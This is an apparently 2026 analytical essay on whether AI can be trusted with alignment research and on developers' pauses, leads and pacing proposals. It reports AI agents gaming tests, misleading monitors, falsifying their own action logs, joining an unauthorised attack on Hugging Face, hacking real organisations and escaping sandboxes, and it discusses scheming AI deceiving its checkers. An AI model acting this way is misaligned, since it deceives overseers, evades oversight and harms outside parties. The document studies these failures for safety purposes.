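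So the first public test did not show investors punishing restraint, but one morning's trading is weak evidence. Investors who expect the company to grow for years may not mind a six-week delay, and some may hope that the laws Amodei wants will slow Anthropic's competitors too. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may legally weigh its mission against profit. This protects them if they choose a costly delay, but investors can still decline to buy the shares afterwards. Many employees of technology companies also hold shares in their employer, so if a long pause lowered the share price, Anthropic could lose some of the talent its influence depends on.

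Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's race to the top also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence. Amodei's answer is that the company has repeatedly given up revenue and "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission, and that the law should now limit how fast every company develops AI.

A legal limit on speed would address the objection better than his company's record does. If every developer faced the same limit, Anthropic could keep competing on safety practices without speeding up its rivals' progress towards superintelligence. Until such a limit exists, the six-week delay is a small test of his theory, because a rival that copied it would be giving up something its customers want.

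## Whether AI can be trusted with safety work when it is strong enough to help

A slower race would give developers more time, but they plan to have AI do much of the safety work in that time. For that, they need AI strong enough to make progress on alignment, and they need to know that the progress is real. This is condition 3, which builders and opponents disagree about more than any other condition.

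### Whether people can recognise good research

Leike's plan depends on his claim that judging an idea is much easier than having one. That is true of many problems. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number can take years of computing, but checking the answer takes one multiplication. If alignment research is like this, people could safely accept work they could not have done themselves.

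Yudkowsky and others doubt that an AI strong enough to help with safety work can be trusted to do it. A flawed alignment proposal can look as good as a sound one until somebody relies on it to control a dangerous system. An AI clever enough to solve alignment could also work out what its checkers find convincing, so if it had aims of its own, it could mislead them. If the checkers approve a flawed method, the next AI inherits the flaw and then helps design its successor.

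Leike's figure of a million AI-generated ideas shows how accurate reviewers would have to be. Suppose 100 of the million are good, and reviewers accept 90% of the good ideas and only 1% of the bad ones. They would accept 90 good ideas and 9,999 bad ones. A second review would help only if it caught mistakes the first had missed.

Scientists do not review AI research very reliably. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, has twice had two committees judge the same papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and that a fresh round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Conference reviewers may have only a few hours for a paper, so a developer that spent months checking one crucial result should do better. But this checking would use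 up much of the time the AI had saved.

Checking can fail even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that developers train AI to produce work that people approve of. On questions that people judge badly, this training removes only the mistakes they notice. AI also makes mistakes that no human would, so reviewers may not think to look for them.

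In most sciences, later experiments expose the errors that reviewers miss. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that a substance called the aether carried light, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. Their error lasted for decades but did little harm. A developer who wrongly believes that a powerful AI is safe may discover the error only after deploying it, when the AI could do serious harm.

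### Work with a score and work without one

How serious this problem is depends on the kind of research. The easiest kind to judge is what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" research, where people only have to check whether some measurement improved. "Normal science", such as biology, takes more judgement, but experiments and mathematics are good ways to settle arguments. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right, and they have a much poorer record of reaching agreement.

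Carlsmith considers much alignment research normal science and is fairly hopeful about automating it. But a developer eventually has to decide what all the experiments imply about a system that could do real harm. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people could get this judgement badly wrong even if every experiment were correct.

They give the example of ten papers that each offer evidence that a new AI is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people initially see a 50% chance that the AI is dangerous in this way, and that each paper's result is four times as likely if the AI is safe. Ten independent results would cut the chance to about one in a million. But suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and the results would then have looked just as good for a dangerous AI,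 the chance that the AI is dangerous is still about 9%. An eleventh paper based on the same theory would hardly change that. Copies of one AI are especially likely to share such assumptions because they share their training.

Errors also accumulate over generations of AI. If each generation had a 5% chance of wrongly approving its successor, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be about 40%.

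When people can't evaluate an AI's work directly, Carlsmith suggests predicting how it will behave by examining its internals and studying its behavior on tasks they can evaluate. He thinks this can work very well unless the AI is scheming, which means hiding its aims to gain power. A scheming AI could do excellent work wherever people can evaluate it and sabotage the rest. It could also hold back its best ideas, so reviewers could not evaluate them. Carlsmith hopes first that such an AI will not arise or that people will catch it. They might still get good research out of one they had failed to reform, but he calls that option "quite scary".

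### Fixing faults that have a score

Anthropic has tested AI on the kind of alignment work that is easiest to check. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known faults in much smaller models. The faults included deception, agreeing with whatever the user believes, revealing private information and making claims a source doesn't support.

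Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote down a training method and submitted its code to an AI monitor for approval. It then trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, using what the other agents had posted. The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed, so a method that raised the model's test result from 60% to 80% would score 50%.

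To make this score hard to game, the researchers combined three to five tests for each fault so that a method scored zero if the result on any one test did not improve. They also rejected methods that made a model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents made progress on all ten faults. For each fault, their top-scoring method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the researchers had agents optimise a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so the agents' success depended on people choosing several good tests beforehand.

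Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years of work on AI safety and had each published on at least one of the faults. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150 an hour.

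The paper does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could see a score and revise their methods but the humans could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many attempts is partly luck. If 150 methods were all equally good, and chance typically moved each score by two points, the top one would score about five points too high. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact, so the agents had little to beat.

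Starting from a human idea did not help the agents either. They did about as well in 30 runs that began with one as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues conclude that people could choose the tests, let AI find promising methods, and then refine those methods themselves. This is good evidence for Leike's side for faults that people can measure.

The plan needs a weaker AI to align a stronger one at every step, and the study also includes a small test of whether this can work. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. However, Sonnet had been optimizing for scores on that same kind of audit. The two models were also only two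 points apart on a general capability index (156 and 158), and the early version had already received some alignment-relevant training.

Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the monitor that approved their plans. None of the methods the study reports came from these attempts. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor that approved the code and the reviewer that confirmed the cheating ran on the same model as the agents and may have shared its blind spots.

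Researchers can't build a test for a fault they haven't noticed. Chen and colleagues also warn that some faults may appear only after an AI has worked for days, so each experiment could take days instead of half an hour. Alignment research would then fall behind capability research.

### Answering open questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested what AI does when it has no score to improve. They took unpublished papers that two groups of researchers had written for NeurIPS and gave each paper's central question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for AI use, additional credit for computing, and internet access. The two groups then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

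The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six. The agents first proposed directions much like the authors' own. They then tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, found nothing, and presented this as a substantial result. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their AI credit unspent.

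In safety research, presenting a weak negative result as a strong one could be dangerous. If a model deceives people in 1% of conversations, a test of 50 conversations has about a 60% chance of finding no deception. A researcher who then reported that the model was honest would be relying on a test too small to support that conclusion.

These failures were easy to see. The agents had sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. The agents usually responded by adding caveats. This somewhat supports Leike, because the AI reviewers recognised faults that the AI authors failed to fix. Opponents worry more about research that persuades both AI and human reviewers but is still wrong, and the agents produced no such research.

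Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the software OpenAI designed for it, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to try newer models.

### When an AI's score depends on cheating

A developer also needs to know how capable its AI is, since it wants a system that can do useful research but can't yet escape control. GPT-5.6 Sol made its capabilities hard to measure by cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks and estimated its "50% time horizon", which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

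In some runs the model looked for hidden tests or answers instead of solving the problem. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and got very different estimates depending on how it counted those runs:

| How METR counted the runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
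| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Counting those runs as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do, but counting them as failures may miss tasks it could have done without cheating. METR relied instead on other test results from OpenAI and on the general trend, and judged that the model was not far ahead of competing models and could not fully automate AI research.

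METR was somewhat reassured that the model's faults, including its cheating, were fairly obvious and that OpenAI had detected and disclosed them. It thinks OpenAI would therefore probably notice something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. This inference is reasonable, but less so for a model that hides its faults well, and the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI could review METR's post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

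### Agents that went beyond their tasks

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began as a test of hacking ability. OpenAI asked each agent to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden answer, working alone and without internet access. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task.

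Many of these agents were working on exercises that may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed during the incident. Most agents had already worked out the hidden answer by cheating. They believed that an automated grader would also check how they had found it, and they attacked Hugging Face partly to learn how to fool that check. The grader OpenAI used did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

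Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack quickly took part, though many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and some refused to join. At least a fifth of the agents they studied also showed clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small falsifications. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the automated grader, not people. This would still be a problem if automated graders did most of the checking, as they probably would if AI produced research faster than people could read it.

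This investigation was independent but brief. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at one week of events. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, though they say they disclosed any removals that were important to their conclusions.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It blamed the agents' habit of cheating for higher scores, their persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, their unauthorised communication, and their readiness to adopt one another's goals. It also blamed its own failure to apply the protections it uses for customers. In later tests, the software and instructions that OpenAI gives its public models made this kind of attack more than 100 times less likely. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, but nobody had turned it on for these tests.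 Automated alignment research would also take place inside the company, so these protections would help only if OpenAI used them there too. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Monitoring also requires somebody to act on what it finds. In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using unauthorised communication and internet access, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not understand how serious it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them. In September, Kahn reported evidence that a different group of OpenAI agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, and that the company had not disclosed it.

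The incident matters for alignment research because alignment may also be a task the AI cannot solve. An AI that cannot show that its successor is safe might say so, or it might produce whatever satisfies the grader. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. OpenAI now says that it rewards models for recognising an impossible task and stopping. If that training works, it will address the behaviour that would do the most damage in an AI doing safety research.

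After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. CyberScoop reported that two of the three had not noticed.

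Anthropic gave a different explanation from OpenAI's. Valverde (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* that the models were supposed to attack simulated targets, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic says that the models were not deliberately trying to escape. The three models responded very differently to signs that the targets were real. CyberScoop reports that Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noticed the signs but decided that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computer's date was in 2026. An unreleased model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

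The newest model's behaviour is encouraging, but three incidents are too few to show a trend. Mythos 5's mistake may be the most relevant to safety research, because that work consists largely of noticing inconvenient evidence and taking it seriously.

Citing the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei argues that a group of agents with greater abilities but the same tendency to misbehave could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the whole internet. This is a forecast, but it is based on the sensible point that an AI can become more capable without becoming better behaved.

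### What would bear on stronger systems

Some of these results apply only to the AI of 2026. A newer model may soon write a paper that Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers would accept. METR's estimates and the 2.4% rate of cheating come from particular models in particular tests. None of these experiments used an AI better at alignment research than the people checking it, the case Leike and Yudkowsky disagree about.

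Researchers can imitate that case by making the checkers weaker. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts AI help with questions that normally only experts can judge, and comparing their answers with the experts'. They also suggest telling an AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers and testing whether another team, with its own AI, can find them. Leike's claim would be much more believable if the checkers kept succeeding as the gap in ability grew. If they began to fail at a fairly small gap, developers would know they could not rely on human approval beyond it.

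Chen and colleagues' experiment with Sonnet and Opus would also be better evidence about stronger systems if the gap between the models were wider. The aligned model would then have to stay aligned through long further training on other tasks, which the researchers have not tested. It would also be useful to see a new fault predicted correctly before it appeared. The researchers propose training a model to predict which new faults the next generation of AI will have, before anyone builds it. Developers could check its predictions against each new generation to learn whether they can foresee faults they have no tests for yet.

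Developers also need to know why their agents misbehaved. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training caused the behaviour, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies would remove the cause. A remedy that removed the cause might also work for the next model, but if it only blocked one way of misbehaving, a more capable model could look for another.

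METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. Pachocki has warned that OpenAI's newest models are harder to monitor, which makes this possibility harder to rule out. METR adds that the usual tests before a model's release cannot show whether this has happened, because finding out takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

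## Whether a lead will last and be spent on safety

Finding and repairing a hidden fault in a powerful AI takes time. Under condition 4, a developer gets that time from a lead or from an agreement with its rivals. Under condition 6, it must also use the time well and stop if its methods are failing. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work for safety, which provides some evidence on both conditions.

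### How long leads last

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the top place among AI models changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. A new leader may be only slightly better than the old one, and a company that loses first place can regain it with its next model. Even so, a developer that needs a year of undisturbed safety work can't count on a lead lasting that long.

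Amodei's estimate of a few months between American developers allows for longer leads than public rankings show, perhaps because the rankings miss models that companies have not released publicly. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that holding it back had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

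ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines why China isn't further behind. It cites Epoch's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, and adds about two months because American companies often keep their best models private for longer. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so seven months is also a rough estimate of the open-weight lag, at the top of the UK AI Security Institute's range for that lag on cyber tasks.

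The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the leading American developers have 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones. That alone should put the American developers about 13 months ahead. IFP thinks Chinese developers make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. They can also buy training data cheaply a few months after American companies paid full price for it.

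If China's position depends this much on following closely, an American slowdown would slow China too. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have no new models to learn from during that time, and the gap might hardly change. A limit on computing power would shorten the lead more, but perhaps by less than it seems. Sixteen times the computing power is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth an equal share of the 13 months, halving America's computing power would shorten the lead by a little over three months. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably slow down without losing its lead.

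American companies are also trying to make distillation harder, partly by hiding their models' reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data copied this way by 90 to 99%, but it expects the copiers to find ways around them. If the measures held, the lead over China could grow towards 13 months, but they would not lengthen the much shorter leads American companies have over one another.

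### How AI-assisted research changes a lead

Suppose one developer is three months ahead of its rival, and its newest AI doubles the speed of its research. If the rival never gets a similar AI, the leader does twelve months' worth of research in the next six months while the rival does six. The lead then grows from three months' worth of work to nine.

But if the rival gets an equally good AI three months after the leader did, it speeds up too and still reaches every milestone three months after the leader. Because each month now contains twice as much progress, the leader's model is further ahead in capability, and the leader's safety researchers have twice as much new capability to understand in the same three months.

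AI-assisted research can also make a lead disappear faster. If the leader stops all work when it is three months ahead, a rival working at the old pace catches up in three months, while one whose research runs twice as fast catches up in about six weeks. A developer that wants to spend its lead on safety would do best to spend it before its rivals have AI that speeds up research.

There may be little time to make AI safe. The blog post *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026) describes how a METR report led many people in November to reconsider their forecasts. Christiano, who argued in 2022 that the danger could fade without a decisive act, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. He wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

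### Promises to stop

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made the unusual promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The clause addresses the fear that a close race would leave no time for precautions, since two developers who join forces no longer have to rush to beat each other.

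Under the clause, OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough to help, and it has never announced that any rival is. The clause also suits a race between two developers better than the race of 2026. If OpenAI joined Anthropic, the two would still face competition from Google, xAI, Meta and several Chinese companies. In its statement of 30 November 2026, OpenAI instead hopes for "a competitive AI ecosystem in which many companies can succeed", with common standards to keep the competition safe.

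In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its own models were about to become too capable for its existing safeguards. It modelled the policy's safety levels loosely on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that such policies share.

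Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic now relies more on published plans for its safety work and on regular risk reports. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier.

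In the discussion of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a commenter makes a similar argument with numbers. If a company thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well when it builds quickly, and a 60% chance when somebody else does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. That is correct if only the first company to finish matters, but much less clear if any one company's failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.

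Critics saw the new policy as a retreat, and Transformer headlined its report "The end of voluntary pauses". A promise to pause matters most in a close race, when a developer is most tempted to skip precautions, but the new policy excuses Anthropic from pausing then. Since leads are usually short, the exception could cover most of the situations for which people wanted the promise. In Anthropic's defence, a promise it would have broken under pressure was always of little use, and governments can plan better if they know a company won't stop alone.

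In June 2026 Anthropic called on the major AI laboratories to slow down or pause together. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly applied to sell shares to the public only days earlier. Tech Trenches criticized the proposal as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will", meaning that some rival would always refuse to take part.

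Amodei still promises to stop if safe AI starts to look impossible, but thezvi objects that he doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely or how the company would find out if it couldn't. Anthropic has not said what evidence would change its mind, so its employees and outsiders can't tell when it ought to stop.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

Voluntary pauses continued after Anthropic's change. OpenAI paused some of its training twice within seven months. In August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". It had stopped reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two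 weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety.

OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes the company's plan to first do smaller training runs and tests to gather more evidence of alignment. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement.

The second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models and told teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the internet. OpenAI says they found no easy way to escape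 and reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. It repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days.

So OpenAI saw some of its methods failing and stopped, as condition 6 requires. But it also decided for itself when it was safe to continue. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

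The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests. A company that holds back a finished model loses revenue, but its researchers may still be able to learn from the model and build on it.

OpenAI's rivals kept launching models during its September pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training. Google restricted access to the model at first. Developers prepare such models over months, so the launches do not show that either company sped up because OpenAI had stopped. But OpenAI could see that its pause had not led either company to delay its launch.

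Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027 because it decided that it first needed better alignment and better security against theft. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic says no accident prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and other safety projects.

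Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see when it starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. But there is some evidence that the delay is real. On 26 October, a month before Amodei's essay, Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement there could have brought legal trouble. METR's staff inside the company may be able to check whether Anthropic uses the time as it says it will.

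### How much time the delays buy

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead and most of the seven weeks that a model typically spends in first place. But it is only 12 to 23% of the 6 to 12 months that Amodei treats as the usual limit of America's lead over China.

These percentages apply only if the company's progress stops for six weeks. But Anthropic has delayed only one stage of work on one model. Its other research continues, so the model it starts training in January can include any improvements its researchers find in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates for the AI Futures Project that the delay will postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

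If Lifland is right, Anthropic has given up much less than half of its lead, and the world has gained very little time from the delay. The delay could still be worthwhile. A thief who copied the new model would get its capabilities without Anthropic's controls, so it makes sense to improve security before the model exists.

Amodei's other measure, the 14-day wait, applies only to research that would make future models more capable. Anthropic may use a new model for alignment, security and safety work immediately. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait much longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and let a government agency extend the wait substantially. He sees this as a way to prevent full recursive self-improvement without banning the ordinary use of AI in research.

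In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the idea with the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. The table combines their results with Lifland's median estimates, which also come from the AI Futures Project's modelling.

| Wait before a new model may help build others | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
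|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The total delay can be longer than a single wait because developers must wait again after each new model. It is still fairly short because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. By these estimates, a 60-day wait would produce a total delay of about four months, much less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes to gain. The estimates are uncertain, and their agreement is weak evidence because the models used to produce them are closely related.

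Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to people driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants them to stop the car, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Häggström assumes that a self-improving AI might go through six more generations before reaching dangerous capabilities. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days.

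Lifland is more positive about the 14-day wait. He calls it "non-negligible" and thinks it is useful for developers to practise this way of slowing down. Amodei has said the wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). But Anthropic will have to decide which research counts as safety work, which is often hard to separate from capabilities research. For instance, a better test for deception may also show researchers how to make a model more reliable and therefore more useful.

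Competition probably explains why Anthropic waits 14 days but wants the law to require at least 60. On Lifland's figures, a 60- to 90-day wait would set a company back two to five months, depending on the milestone. A company that adopted it alone could lose an entire three-month lead. If a law imposed the same wait on every American developer, their order would stay roughly the same, and only the lead over foreign developers would shrink.

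### Why both companies want rules for everyone

When OpenAI announced its August pause, Pachocki told reporters that people should start building tools to coordinate such pacing "across labs and across countries", Fortune reports. IFP reports that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had already asked the American government in July to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

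Rules that keep every company in its current place would also suit the company in front, so critics have reason to suspect Anthropic's motives. But a careful developer can delay for long only if its rivals have to wait too, and any rule that makes them wait will help the leader to some extent. Amodei's proposal also includes terms that don't favour his company. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies that follow the rules to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

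Amodei also wants the government to have more power than Anthropic asked for earlier in the year. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the government be able to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models. In November, he proposed that it also be able to block a company from training a model or using it internally if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public. A rule about commercial releases would not have covered the models behind the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing them internally.

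Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces OpenAI's proposed capability limits to an essay Pachocki published on 22 November. He asked developers to agree in advance on how much their monitoring must improve before each threshold. A developer that could not monitor its model well enough would have to stop at the first threshold.

OpenAI would define the thresholds partly by "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that gives each correct next piece of a text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Developers can calculate perplexity during training, before anyone knows what dangerous things the model can do, so it could serve as an early warning.

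But perplexity is an imperfect measure of danger. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki admitted it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within the limit while making a model much more capable in practice, which is why OpenAI wants to use other tests as well. OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has changed over time, but outsiders cannot verify the figures because it calculated them with internal code.

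The promises and proposals differ in what would make a developer stop or slow down, and in who would decide:

| Promise or proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What is undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | A safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first | OpenAI | How careful the rival must be |
| Anthropic's original policy (2023) | Its models are about to outgrow its safeguards | Anthropic | At first, the safeguards for the most capable models |
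| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Serious danger while Anthropic has a significant lead | Anthropic | How large a lead is significant |
| Amodei's proposed law | An unacceptable risk, or a new model with "significantly greater" capabilities, which starts the 60- to 90-day wait | A government agency | Which risks are unacceptable, and which models start the wait |
| OpenAI's proposed standards | A model is about to pass a threshold without good enough monitoring | Not settled | The thresholds, the standard of monitoring and the penalties |

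Both of the new proposals would take the final decision away from the company that developed the model, or at least hold that company to a common standard. This would improve on the earlier promises, which each company could interpret or rewrite alone. But developers could relax OpenAI's limits over time, and Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology who commented on OpenAI's statement, thinks this amounts to having no limits. A fixed limit could also be a mistake, because nobody yet knows which level of capability is dangerous, but a limit that developers can raise whenever they reach it does not constrain them.

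Lifland doubts that regulators can judge each model's danger reliably. He would rather limit how much computing power companies may use for AI research, because inspectors can measure computing power more easily than risk. He still agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous models, since he trusts companies even less to weigh public safety against their own interests.

Lifland and Amodei disagree more deeply about how much time developers need. Amodei seems to think that a slowdown by the United States and its allies could make the risk very small, while Lifland believes that making it that small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, even on the 13-month estimate. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to persuade China that it is serious about an agreement. If China refused, he would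 have the United States resume as slowly as it could without falling behind.

ChinaTalk's argument suggests that a unilateral slowdown of some months is safer than many people assume, but it doesn't support one of many years. Amodei wants the government to seek cooperation with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. thezvi would like him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. His answer would show whether he objects to a pause mainly because the others won't agree, or whether he would choose to accept some risk for the benefits of AI even if nobody were forcing him to race.

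## Whether the plans are specific enough to judge

Outsiders have to guess Amodei's answer because Anthropic, like its rivals, publishes its aims and its next few steps but little about how it will get from those steps to its aims. They can check whether the company issues a risk report on time, but not whether its strategy as a whole is working, because Anthropic has not said what the strategy should have achieved by a given date or what result would show that it had failed.

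Critics complain that every leading developer's plans are too vague to judge. This is different from calling a plan dangerous, because people can find the weak step in a dangerous plan and argue about it. If a company leaves that step out, almost any course of events will fit what it has published.

### What critics want the companies to spell out

Some safety researchers argued in 2022 that any organisation trying to build AGI needs a plan for using it as well as for aligning it, and should look for the pivotal act that requires the least from the AI. Others replied that people who chose to advance capabilities had already shown too little judgement to attempt a pivotal act. These critics admitted that they had no plan of their own for solving alignment, though unlike the organisations they criticised, they weren't trying to build AGI.

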